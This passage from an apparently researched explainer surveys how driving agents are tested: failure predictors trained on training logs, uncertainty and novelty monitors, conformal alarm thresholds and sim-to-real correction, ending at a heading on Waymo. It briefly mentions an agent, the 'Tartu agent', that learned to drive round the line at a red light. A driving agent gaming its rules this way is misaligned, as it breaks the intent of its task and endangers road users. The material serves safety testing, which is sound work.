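The predictor estimates

f(x) = P(failure | starting condition x)

Here x is everything the tester can set before the drive, such as the shape of the road. The probability is taken over whatever the tester can't set, such as noise and the agent's own random choices. A failure predictor produces its prediction before the drive begins, unlike a monitor, which runs while the agent drives.

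A good agent fails too rarely for us to learn f by running the finished agent on random scenarios and training a classifier on the outcomes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a paper from DeepMind, describes a simulated humanoid robot that has to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 episodes of training, the robot fell once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting 100 falls would take 11 million episodes, more than 35 times as many as the training took.

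The researchers used the training log, which records each episode's starting condition x, a description θ of the agent at that time, and the outcome. In the simplest case, θ is a single number showing how far training had progressed. A neural network learns to predict the outcome from x and θ. The researchers left out the earliest episodes, when the agent failed very often.

A simplified example shows why weaker versions are useful. Suppose that failure factorises into the difficulty of the scenario, g, and the weakness of the agent, h:

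f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

An early version of an agent might crash on 20% of tracks with a hairpin and 0.2% of other tracks. If the finished agent is 100 times more reliable on both, it crashes on 0.2% of tracks with a hairpin and 0.002% of the others. Tracks with a hairpin are 100 times as dangerous as other tracks for both versions, but the early version crashes 100 times as often, so fewer episodes are needed to find this pattern.

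The network may still estimate h badly for the finished agent, because it has few examples of that agent failing. This doesn't affect a search, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. It doesn't affect importance sampling either, since the scores only set how often to test each scenario relative to the others.

### Results for a racing car and a humanoid

The driving experiment used TORCS, a car racing simulator, with no other cars on the track. Twelve numbers describe the shape of each track. A failure is a collision with a wall. To find one, the program generates 1,000 random tracks, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this with new tracks until the agent crashes.

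Across five agents, this took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The median time fell from 2.7 hours to about a minute, plus five minutes to train the predictor. As described earlier, using the predictor also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three, from 11,000 to 750.

The humanoid is a better test of rare failures, because an agent that crashes on one track in 1,000 is far from safe. For the humanoid, the search took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and the estimate needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000.

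A simpler method replays the scenarios in the log where earlier versions of the agent failed. On the humanoid, this method took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and for one agent it found none. It can only repeat old scenarios, and the finished agent may have learned to handle all of them.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method independently on an agent that brakes for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In one task only the initial speed varied, and in the other the road also had a patch with different grip. The predictor found a failure after an average of 6 episodes in the first task and 36 in the second, compared with 10,738 and 22,252 for random testing.

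However, they found that the predictor's quality varied greatly depending on how training had gone. They give no figures, but attribute this to the uneven progress of training, which can make earlier failures a poor guide to later ones. Smaller training updates helped only a little. They also fitted a second model to the starting conditions of known failures and updated it whenever the search found a new failure. Alternating between the two models cut the averages to 3 and 5 episodes.

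### Indago and its successor

Ranking random scenarios works only if some of them are dangerous. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that alters scenarios to make them more dangerous. It calculates which feature most influences the predicted chance of failure and changes that one. In a parking scenario, for example, it might turn the car to face away from its space. Indago runs the agent only on the final scenario.

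The tests used a car that has to park among other cars, a walking humanoid and a small car that steers round a track using camera images. Hill climbing improves one scenario step by step, while a genetic algorithm mixes and mutates a population of scenarios. In the versions shown here, both started from failures in the training log. The table gives the average number of failures in 100 tests.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Track driving |
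|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring random scenarios | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replayed training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The agents could have avoided these failures, because they learned to handle all of them after some more training. But the predictors were not very accurate. In parking, only 24% of the scenarios that the predictor flagged were failures, and it flagged only 17% of all failures. That is poor for a classifier but can be enough to guide a search toward scenarios where failures are more common.

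The genetic algorithm found more failures than the other search methods, but many were alike. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failing parking scenarios by similarity. The genetic algorithm's 27 failures fell into about half of the groups, while the 13 from hill climbing covered all of them.

Indago's successor, Indago-Nexus, rewards a scenario both for its predicted chance of failure and for differing from those already chosen. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) compared it with Indago's genetic algorithm over 50 runs. The median number of distinct types of failure rose from 5 to 7 in parking and from 3 to 5.5 in track driving, but stayed at 1 for the humanoid. In parking, the total number of failures fell from 14.5 to 10, a reasonable trade-off for an engineer who wants to find different weaknesses.

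A predictor's accuracy may be a poor guide to its value in a search. *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis (Montero González, 2025), replaced Indago's parking predictor with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. The search found 27.8% more failures, although two standard measures of the predictor's accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because a search uses only the highest scores, while accuracy measures cover the whole test set.

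### DreamTest and imagined drives

Indago's predictors learn only from each episode's starting condition and outcome. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the whole log to train a world model, a network that predicts how an episode will unfold.

Given a starting condition, DreamTest predicts the agent's first action, the situation that follows, the next action, and so on. At each step t, it also estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that such an ending would be a failure. The score for one imagined episode is

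s = Σₜ P(episode ends at t) × P(failure if it ends at t)

Suppose the imagined car has a 30% chance of ending its drive at a sharp bend, where 90% of endings would be failures, and otherwise reaches the finish safely. The episode's score is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. DreamTest imagines several episodes from the same start and averages their scores. Because Xu and colleagues gave failures extra weight in training, a score of 0.27 does not mean a 27% chance of failure, and the average is useful only for ranking scenarios.

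#### How well it ranks scenarios

If only 1% of scenarios end in failure, a predictor that never predicts failure is right 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore use the area under the precision–recall curve. They rank the scenarios by score and predict failure for those above a cut-off. Precision is the share of scenarios above the cut-off that fail, and recall is the share of all failures that are above it. The area is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect predictor has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area equal to the failure rate.

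In parking, the failure rate is 1.4%, so 1,000 scenarios contain about 14 failures. DreamTest's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.12. If its precision is 12% once it has found half the failures, a tester would run about 58 scenarios to find those 7, compared with about 500 in random order.

The table compares DreamTest with the best of the other predictors on each measure. In the last two rows, each method combined ten copies of its predictor with whichever search worked best. A new failure is one whose starting condition does not match that of any failure in the log.

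| Measure | Parking | Humanoid | Track driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| Precision–recall area, DreamTest | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Precision–recall area, best other | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| New failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| New failures in 50 tests, best other | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The differences in new failures are statistically significant for parking and track driving, but not for the humanoid. Random testing found fewer than one new failure in 50 track-driving tests, although a failure rate of 12.8% would produce about six. The tracks in the log may have been harder than the random ones.

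Imagined episodes help most when failure depends on what happens after the start. Xu and colleagues also scored scenarios with the same trained network but without imagined episodes. Measured against the logged outcomes, the area fell from 0.39 to 0.18 in track driving but barely changed for the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it will fall. The imagined drives only roughly match real ones. On the track, an imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real one crashed, but the ranking can still be useful.

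Even the count of new failures can mislead, because an old scenario with a tiny change counts as new. When Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm in track driving, about 37 of the 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact repeats from the log. Indago's 42 failures in track driving may also include repeats, since Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure.

#### Scenarios outside the training data

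Xu and colleagues also built five test sets to see how well the predictor works on unfamiliar scenarios. Because the sets have different failure rates, the area under the ROC curve is easier to compare across them. This area is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Test set | ROC area | ROC area on familiar scenarios |
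|---|---|---|
| Parking in slots missing from the data | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Parking from more extreme starting positions | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid, most unusual 20% of starting heights | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid, most unusual 5% of starting heights | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Track driving, most curved 20% of tracks | 0.75 | 0.83 |

DreamTest predicted failure well at extreme values of familiar quantities but much worse with new parking slots, where no other predictor scored above 0.64. The humanoid and track sets come from the extreme ends of random pools, so they are closer to rare scenarios than to unseen ones. None of the sets contains a new kind of hazard, such as a burning lorry, and these predictors could not represent one because the numbers that describe a track or a car park cannot encode it.

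### When the log is out of date

Each outcome in the log comes from the version of the agent that was driving at the time. Xu and colleagues call a label stale if the finished agent gets a different result in the same scenario. They ran the finished agent on thousands of logged scenarios to measure how common stale labels are.

| Task | Scenarios rerun | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Labels changed |
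|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.9% |
| Track driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 10.0% |

The percentages in the last column look small because most scenarios were passes both times. The finished agent passed about 60% of the scenarios logged as failures in parking and for the humanoid, and nearly 40% in track driving. Of the scenarios that the finished agent failed, an earlier version had passed roughly 30% in parking, about 45% in track driving and 57% for the humanoid.

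These shares probably overstate how much the agents changed. Each scenario was rerun only once, and an agent that fails half the time will often get a different result by luck. During training, agents also take random actions to explore, which can cause failures that the finished agent would avoid. For the humanoid, almost equal numbers of labels changed in each direction, which is what luck alone would produce.

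The stale labels also barely affected DreamTest's predictions. DreamTest learned from the old labels, but when Xu and colleagues checked it against the new ones, its area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 in parking and from 0.81 to 0.80 for the humanoid, and stayed at 0.83 in track driving. Many individual outcomes had changed, but the same kinds of scenario were still difficult.

Designers can reduce staleness by discarding more of the early log, but this also removes failures that the predictor could have learned from. In Indago, discarding the first 50% of training produced the best parking predictor, while discarding only the first 10% produced the best humanoid predictor.

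### Choosing among checkpoints

A failure predictor can also help engineers choose which version of an agent to use. During training, they save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* compares 50 checkpoints of the humanoid, evenly spaced through training after an initial period.

After 500,000 episodes of random testing, more than the training had used, 36 of the 50 checkpoints had never fallen, so the test couldn't rank those 36. If the episodes were shared equally, each checkpoint had 10,000. A policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of completing 10,000 without a fall, and one that falls once in 20,000 has a 61% chance. When the predictor chose the starting postures, the weak checkpoints soon fell, and the policy selected by this test was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

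To check the result, the researchers ran every checkpoint 160,000 times, which took 231 days of processor time. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, and the final checkpoint was not a dependable choice. Expected return usually rises fairly steadily, so an engineer who watched only the return would miss this. According to the researchers, too few failures occur during training for it to reduce them effectively.

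An engineer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate out of 50 should test it again on new scenarios, because that estimate is likely to be too low by chance.

### Whether a training run will produce a safe policy

Engineers also want to know before training how likely a run is to produce a safe policy, or at least to recognise a bad run early. The experiments described here provide only weak evidence on either question.

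The most reliable of the five driving agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* crashed about once in 2,700 random tracks and the least reliable once in 200, a 13-fold difference. But the paper does not report whether the agents differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the random choices in training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on constrained training, collision rates varied widely between seeds, but those agents crashed in about a fifth of their drives, so the result may not apply to agents that rarely crash.

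Five seeds are also too few to show that a training method is reliable. Even if all five runs produce a safe policy, the share of unsafe runs could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 runs, all of them safe. A full Gigaflow run takes up to ten days, so 59 of them could occupy one machine for more than a year and a half.

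Testing the resulting policies would require additional runs, but predictors could reduce the number. At the rates in the TORCS experiment, estimating the failure probability of 59 policies to within a factor of three would take about 44,000 runs with predictors and 650,000 without. Each policy would need its own predictor, trained on that policy's log.

None of these studies tests whether signals from early in training can predict how safe the final policy will be. Testing this would require many complete runs of the same code, with a failure rate measured for each final policy. Early signals may predict final safety poorly, since reliability rose and fell across the humanoid checkpoints within a single run. A developer can avoid needing a forecast by training several policies and testing them all, but has to repeat the work every time the agent is retrained.

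### When the finished agent fails in new ways

The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in the same sorts of scenario as earlier versions. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* acknowledges that learning from those versions is not enough if their failures look nothing like the finished agent's.

Some failures require skill, such as the Tartu agent's trick of driving round the line at a red light. An early version that can barely stay in its lane could not do this, so its log would contain no examples of it.

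Suppose the finished agent fails in one scenario in 1,000. Half of these failures happen on sharp bends, where earlier versions also crashed, and the other half come from a new behaviour at junctions. The predictor has learned that sharp bends are dangerous and junctions are safe. A tester who always runs the scenario that the predictor rates riskiest out of 1,000 will keep testing sharp bends and find failures quickly. The engineers can then halve the failure rate by fixing how the agent drives on bends, but the remaining failures will all be at junctions, where the predictor misses them.

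Counting the failures a predictor finds doesn't show how many it misses. The failure probability estimates are a better check, because the researchers compared them with the results of millions of random runs. A predictor that missed most failures would probably not have kept the TORCS estimates within a factor of three of the true rate. But one that missed half of them, as in the example, could have, since its estimate would be too low by only a factor of two. The predictor still outperformed random testing when the researchers tried other tolerances.

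Biagiola and Tonella tested a milder version of the problem, in which replaying failures from training rarely makes the trained agent fail. They trained new agents on easier scenarios, with no parked cars in the parking task and gentler bends on the track. Replaying the failures from this training caused only one failure in 100 tests in each of the parking and humanoid tasks, and two in track driving. A search that started from random scenarios and used the usual predictor as a guide found three in each task.

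A second predictor, which learned how close each episode came to failure, did better overall. Using measures such as how far the car strayed from the centre of the track, it found 3 failures in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in track driving. The log therefore still held useful information about the agents' weaknesses after the recorded failures no longer made them fail, and much of that information was in the near misses. To use near misses, designers have to know how to measure closeness to failure. In parking, where the measure was episode length, the second predictor found no more failures than the first.

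A further weakness here is that DreamTest generates imagined drives with a copy of the policy learned from the logged actions, not with the finished agent's policy. Those actions came from many versions of the agent, so a habit that appeared late in training would make up only a small part of the data. Xu and colleagues propose using the finished agent's policy in future work.

A predictor can also treat unfamiliarity as a sign of likely failure. The humanoid predictor in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* compares each new starting posture with the 32 most similar ones in the log, and predicts a higher chance of failure when none is close. This helps predict failures from unusual starting conditions, but not failures at an ordinary junction where only the agent's behaviour has changed.

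An engineer can partly check the assumption by training a predictor on the log's earlier episodes and measuring how well it ranks the failures in the later ones. If the ranking gets much worse as the gap between the training and test episodes grows, the agent's weaknesses are changing and the predictor is unlikely to predict the finished agent's failures well. A good result is less conclusive, because a log of 300,000 episodes would probably not include a new kind of failure that happens once in a million episodes.

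## Using an agent's uncertainty as a warning

Unlike a failure predictor, a runtime monitor reads signals from the agent at every step of the drive, so it can react to things the scenario's description left out, such as a car approaching unusually fast. Some monitors measure how unfamiliar the situation is. Others learn from past failures which signals tend to precede them.

### Lack of data and chance

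Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, so more data would reduce it. More training would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the traffic.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, trained agents to drive a 12-metre lorry across a junction where obstacles hide the crossing cars. In sparse traffic, an agent that maximised its average return crossed at full speed and collided in 10.8% of test drives. This agent used distributional reinforcement learning, so its estimated returns already included a small chance of a crash. It still crossed at full speed because hidden cars were rare and driving fast gave a higher return on average, so more data would not have changed its choice. Training on the worst half of outcomes instead cut collisions to 0.1% and lengthened the average crossing from 16 to 24 seconds.

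In a separate test, the researchers raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. The agent had no experience of how soon these faster cars would arrive. Its uncertainty about their arrival is epistemic, because practice with faster cars would reduce it.

### Disagreement among value networks

One way to detect epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and see where they disagree. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an ensemble of ten. Each network estimates Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. Each step of experience enters each network's training data with a probability of one half, so the ten learn from different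 samples. The estimate of network k for action a in state s is

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β × p_k(s, a)

Training adjusts f_k, while p_k is a network with fixed random weights, and β sets its influence. Where data is plentiful, f_k learns to cancel the random part and the ten estimates agree. Where data is missing, the random parts are not cancelled, so the estimates tend to differ.

Suppose three such networks each estimate the value of crossing a junction in front of an approaching car. The variance of their estimates is the average squared distance from the mean estimate.

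| Approaching car | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s, common in training | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.03 |
| 23 m/s, absent from training | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 8.7 |

All three networks assign stopping a value of 5. An agent that compares only the means would cross both times. If the designer allows a variance of at most 4, the agent still crosses in front of the slower car, but the faster car triggers a fallback and the agent stops at the line.

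The fallback has to be safe when the warning comes. In the junction study, Hoel and colleagues made the lorry stop only if it could still do so before the junction. If the warning came too late for that, the lorry followed the agent's choice anyway, since stopping among crossing traffic could cause a crash.

### What the ensembles detected

The 2020 study trained a lorry on a one-way motorway, among cars whose preferred speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. Hoel and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. It settled at about 0.01 in familiar traffic, so they set the limit at 0.02 and then tried three situations that training had never included:

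- With an oncoming vehicle, disagreement rose above 0.2, ten times the limit.
- With a stationary vehicle ahead, it passed the limit as soon as the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range. The lorry braked hard and stopped in time. Without the limit it would have hit the vehicle, as a standard agent with one network did.
- With a car approaching from behind at 55 metres per second, it exceeded 0.025 for changing lanes, and the lorry waited until the car had passed.

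These situations were of a new kind, so they are better evidence about unseen scenarios than most tests of driving agents. But each is a single demonstration, and the last one exceeded the limit only slightly.

Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, found that a similar limit on uncertainty removed all collisions from test drives that resembled training, and most of the collisions caused by faster traffic. Their explanation for the first result is that the networks seldom train on rare events, so their random parts remain and their estimates still differ. An ensemble may therefore flag rare scenarios as well as unseen ones.

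The 2021 study combined this signal with a limit on aleatoric uncertainty, measured by the spread of possible returns. In dense but familiar traffic, the agent collided in 0.9% of drives with no limits, 0.3% with the aleatoric limit and none with both. The average crossing time rose from 32 seconds to 47 with the aleatoric limit and 49 with both, so almost all the delay came from the aleatoric limit. When the crossing cars drove faster than in training, a strict limit on disagreement kept collisions close to zero, but more drives ran out of time.

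Ordinary driving tests may not reveal a poor detector. Hoel and colleagues reported that the number of networks and the weight β had little effect on driving in familiar traffic, but with too few networks or too small a β, the ensemble often failed to flag the fast cars. Designers therefore have to test the detector on situations they deliberately left out of training.

#### An early test on new kinds of road

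*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) uses ensembles of planning networks trained by imitation in one CARLA town. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a proposed path. In 50 scenes that ended in a crash, disagreement among the networks four seconds beforehand was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not.

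The planner also compared each path's lowest rating from any network and chose the path where that rating was highest. This raised the success rate from 74% to 87% on unusual turns and from 20% to 42% at roundabouts, compared with a similar planner that had one network. The cautious planner still failed at most roundabouts, because it could recognise unfamiliar roads but had not learned to drive on them.

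### Distance from the training data

Novelty detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, without using the agent's value estimates. Comparing a camera image with millions of stored ones is slow, so some detectors use random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The trained network closely matches the fixed one on inputs similar to its training data and usually does worse on others, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot monitor that adds up this error over a short window of time and combines it with a measure of uncertainty about the next actions. The monitor needs only a few successful runs and no examples of failure.

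Errors in predicted motion can also reveal novelty. Zhou and colleagues flag road users who move in ways that are improbable given the agent's past experience. They also use this test to filter recorded takeovers. If no road user behaved improbably, the method classes the takeover as a casual intervention by the safety driver and discards it. This saves training time, but it would also discard cases where the agent drove badly while other road users behaved normally.

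### Monitors that learn from failures

A monitor can instead learn which patterns of value estimates come before a crash. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built one for agents that estimate a Q-value for every available action. It works in four steps:

1. Run the trained agent many times and label each episode as safe or unsafe.
2. Sort Q-values into buckets of a fixed width. With a width of 0.2, values of 0.45 and 0.55 share a bucket. Situations whose actions all fall in the same buckets count as one state, which reduced 115,730 situations to 136 states in the motorway task.
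3. Train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict from the states visited so far whether the episode will end in a violation.
4. During a drive, update the prediction at every step and raise an alarm when the upper end of its 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

The motorway task has three lanes and lasts at most 30 steps. The monitor was trained on 4,000 episodes, of which 222 were unsafe. In 1,000 new episodes, it predicted 40 of the 59 crashes and raised 46 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 4.8%. The alarm came about three steps before the crash on average, and only one step before in the worst case. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and driving a weak car up a hill, the monitor predicted every violation, on average 104 steps ahead for the pole and 74 for the car.

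Zolfagharian and colleagues let every episode run to its end, so their test measures only the warnings, not how many crashes an emergency manoeuvre would have prevented. Their agent crashed in about 6% of its drives. If an agent crashed in only one drive in 10,000 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 4.8%, there would be about 480 false alarms for every crash. The monitor would also have few unsafe episodes to learn from. The researchers suggest using failures from late in the agent's training, as the predictors in the previous section do.

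Hecker, Dai and Van Gool had already tried to learn a driving model's weaknesses in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), using about 150,000 recorded sequences from Switzerland. They trained a driving model on one third of the data, trained a failure predictor on the model's errors in the second third, and tested both on the rest. The predictor needed separate data because the driving model makes too few errors on its own training data.

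The driving model imitated humans, and a failure meant deviating from the human's steering or speed within two seconds. When the predictor chose which quarter of the time a human should drive, measured safety was higher than when control switched at regular intervals. The gain was 154% for deviations of at least 10 degrees or 5 km/h, but 19% with limits of 5 degrees or 2 km/h. The predictor also outperformed a standard estimate of the model's uncertainty. However, a deviation need not be dangerous. The driving model did not know the route, so turning left where the human turned right counted as a failure.

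### A comparison of monitors

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, compared four monitors on three driving models that plan directly from sensor data. Their own monitor learns to recognize patterns in the models' internal representations of road users, the car itself and the map that occur in the two seconds before a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route. A second monitor, temporal consistency, measures how much the car's plan and controls change over time. The other two check how the plan would fare if traffic didn't behave as predicted.

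The table gives the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing moments shortly before a failure from safe ones on 44 test routes in CARLA. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Driving model | SRP | Temporal consistency | Task-aware risk | Task-relevant failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| UniAD | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| VAD | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

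A monitor that ranks well can still be a poor alarm. When Liang and colleagues set the alarm thresholds beforehand using other routes, as a real user would have to, temporal consistency warned of 60% of DriveTransformer's failures and SRP warned of only 44%. SRP still did better on the other two models. For the DriveTransformer failures that each monitor caught, temporal consistency gave an average of about 1.2 seconds' warning and SRP gave about 1.4. Both gave false alarms at roughly 5% of safe moments, or three seconds per minute of safe driving.

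Part of SRP's advantage may come from learning from failures, which the other monitors did not do. When temporal consistency was also trained on failures, its average warning time on DriveTransformer came within 0.014 seconds of SRP's, with thresholds chosen on the test routes and missed failures counted as zero. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) found that a monitor may not need access to a model's internals. In a test on VAD that defined failure as a large error in the planned path, a monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached an area of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for one that read internal representations.

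Neither comparison included a reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent's value estimates might carry more information about danger, since training fits them to rewards that include crash penalties.

### When the signal is wrong

The networks in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong, because they share a design, a reward and much of their data. They also receive the same observation. If it represents every road user as a box, a burning lorry and a parked lorry can produce the same input. Disagreement, novelty and value estimates will then be the same for both, so a monitor that relies on them cannot tell the two lorries apart.

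Training can also make an agent confident in bad behaviour. If an ensemble were trained on the same experience as the Tartu agent, its members would probably all predict a high return for driving round the line at a red light. A car that waits at a junction forever may also show no sign of uncertainty. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore splits the detection of robot failures between two parts of a monitor. One detects erratic behaviour, and the other detects steady behaviour that makes no progress.

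Familiar scenes can be dangerous through chance alone, as at the hidden junction where the lorry collided in 10.8% of drives. Networks with enough experience of that junction would predict nearly the same average return, so only the spread of returns would show the danger.

False alarms are also common, because most new things on a road are harmless. A car with an unusual shape in the far lane may raise the novelty score without affecting how the agent should drive. If the agent brakes at each false alarm, the monitor can create a hazard for the traffic behind.

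### Choosing the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on one type of error. To limit false alarms, a tester records n safe drives that the monitor did not train on and notes the highest score in each. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 safe drives and α at 5%, k is 95. If a new safe drive comes from the same source as the other 99, it has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. This is because its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five set off the alarm. The 5% limit holds for any distribution of scores, even if the monitor is poor.

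This guarantee does not limit missed failures. A monitor that gives every drive the same score would never raise a false alarm or detect a crash. To limit misses, the tester has to calibrate on failures. With 19 recorded failures and a threshold at the lowest of their peak scores, the chance that the next failure stays below the threshold is at most 1 in 20. A very safe agent may not fail 19 times, so the tester may need to collect failures by searching for them or by using an earlier version of the agent. If those failures differ from the ones the finished agent has in use, the guarantee does not carry over.

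Both guarantees are averages over all drives. If a tenth of drives take place at night, a false-alarm rate of 5% could mean no false alarms by day and false alarms on half of all night drives.

They also require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new drives is equally likely. Unseen scenarios break this condition. If none of the calibration drives contained a burning lorry, a drive with one does not come from the same source, and its score could take any value. A novelty detector may well give it a high score, but calibration does not guarantee this. Retraining the agent also breaks the condition because it changes the scores, so the tester has to calibrate again.

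### Using the signal before deployment

Before the agent drives on the road, engineers can run a monitor over recorded or simulated drives, rank the scenes by their highest uncertainty score, and test the agent on the top ones in closed-loop simulation. Recordings from real roads are especially useful because they can contain things that the training simulator never produces. An ensemble can score each recorded moment without a simulator, so ranking 100,000 scenes takes far less computation than simulating them.

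A recording shows only the views from positions the driver reached. If the agent would have drifted towards the kerb, the ensemble never scores the view from there. Simulated drives include such positions but leave out anything the simulator doesn't model, so the two sources complement each other.

Hoel and colleagues proposed adding high-uncertainty situations to the training simulator but did not test whether this makes the agent safer. An engineer can check whether high uncertainty predicts failure by running the agent on the 500 scenes with the highest uncertainty scores and on 500 random ones. If failures are no more common in the first group, the score does not help in choosing tests.

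Operators can also use these scores to decide where the agent should not drive. If the alarm goes off in 30% of drives through roundabouts and 1% of other drives, the operator could keep the vehicle away from roundabouts until the agent has trained on them. Hecker and colleagues plotted their model's errors on a map and found them concentrated at junctions, on sharp bends, in congested traffic and near crowds of pedestrians. Roads where the alarm never goes off still need testing, because the agent may be failing there without triggering it.

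## From test results to a decision to deploy

Before a driving agent goes onto public roads, its developer has to judge whether simulator results apply there, and then decide which roads, speeds and weather conditions to allow. Waymo's recalls and crash figures from 2025 and 2026 are one way to check such judgements.

### When a simulated failure rate holds on the road

A simulator can misjudge both how often a scenario occurs and how likely the agent is to fail in it.

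An agent's chance of failing depends on how other traffic reacts. If simulated cars always brake when the agent cuts in, cutting in looks safe. Agents trained by self-play also do worse among drivers who behave differently from them. The chance of failing also depends on the sensors. A test that gives the agent exact positions can't include a crash that starts when the agent overlooks a traffic cone.

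Scenario frequencies have to match the roads, hours and seasons in which the vehicle will drive. Suppose an agent drives into a fifth of the lane closures it meets, and fails for other reasons once in a million drives. Its total failure rate then depends heavily on how common closures are.

| Drives that include a closure | Failures at closures, per million drives | All failures, per million drives |
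|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 21 |

If a tester assumes one closure in 100,000 drives and the true figure is one in 10,000, the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of seven. More simulation would not reveal the mistake, because it only measures more precisely what the agent does at a closure. Importance sampling would not reveal it either, because the assumed frequency is part of every weight.

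How often a scenario occurs has to be estimated from real driving, and rare scenarios appear in few recorded drives. Suppose 400,000 recorded drives include four closures. The 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from one in 370,000 drives to one in 39,000. The total failure rate could therefore be from 1.5 to 6.1 per million, even if the simulator reproduced every closure perfectly.

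### Correcting simulated results with a few real drives

Developers can check a simulator by recreating real drives in it and comparing the results. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses such pairs to combine a few real drives with many simulated ones, through a statistical technique called control variates:

estimate = R + β × (S_extra − S_paired)

R is the average result of the real drives, S_paired is the average of their simulated copies, and S_extra is the average of additional simulated drives. The number β sets the strength of the correction.

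Suppose a car's closest approach to another vehicle averages 2.0 metres over 100 real drives. Simulated copies of those drives average 2.4 metres, and 1,000 additional simulated drives average 2.6. The 100 real scenes were apparently tighter than usual by about 0.2 metres. With β at 1, adding this difference to the real average gives an estimate of 2.2 metres. The simulator overstates distances by 0.4 metres, but this error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages.

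With the best choice of β, the share of the variance that the method removes is

ρ² × k/(n + k)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, n is the number of pairs and k is the number of additional simulated drives. In a test at junctions, n was 138, k was 781 and ρ was 0.995. The formula gives a reduction of 84%, close to the 83% that the researchers report. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision.

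That test measured the closest distance to another vehicle, which can be measured on every drive. Crash rates are much harder to estimate this way. If none of 138 real drives ends in a crash, those drives alone can't rule out a crash rate of 2%. The correlation between simulated and real results would probably be lower for crashes too. If a simulator reproduced half of the real crashes, and half of the crashes it simulated were false, ρ would be about 0.5, and the method would remove at most a quarter of the variance. The method also can't correct for a hazard that appears in neither the real drives nor the simulated ones.

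### How Waymo tests its software

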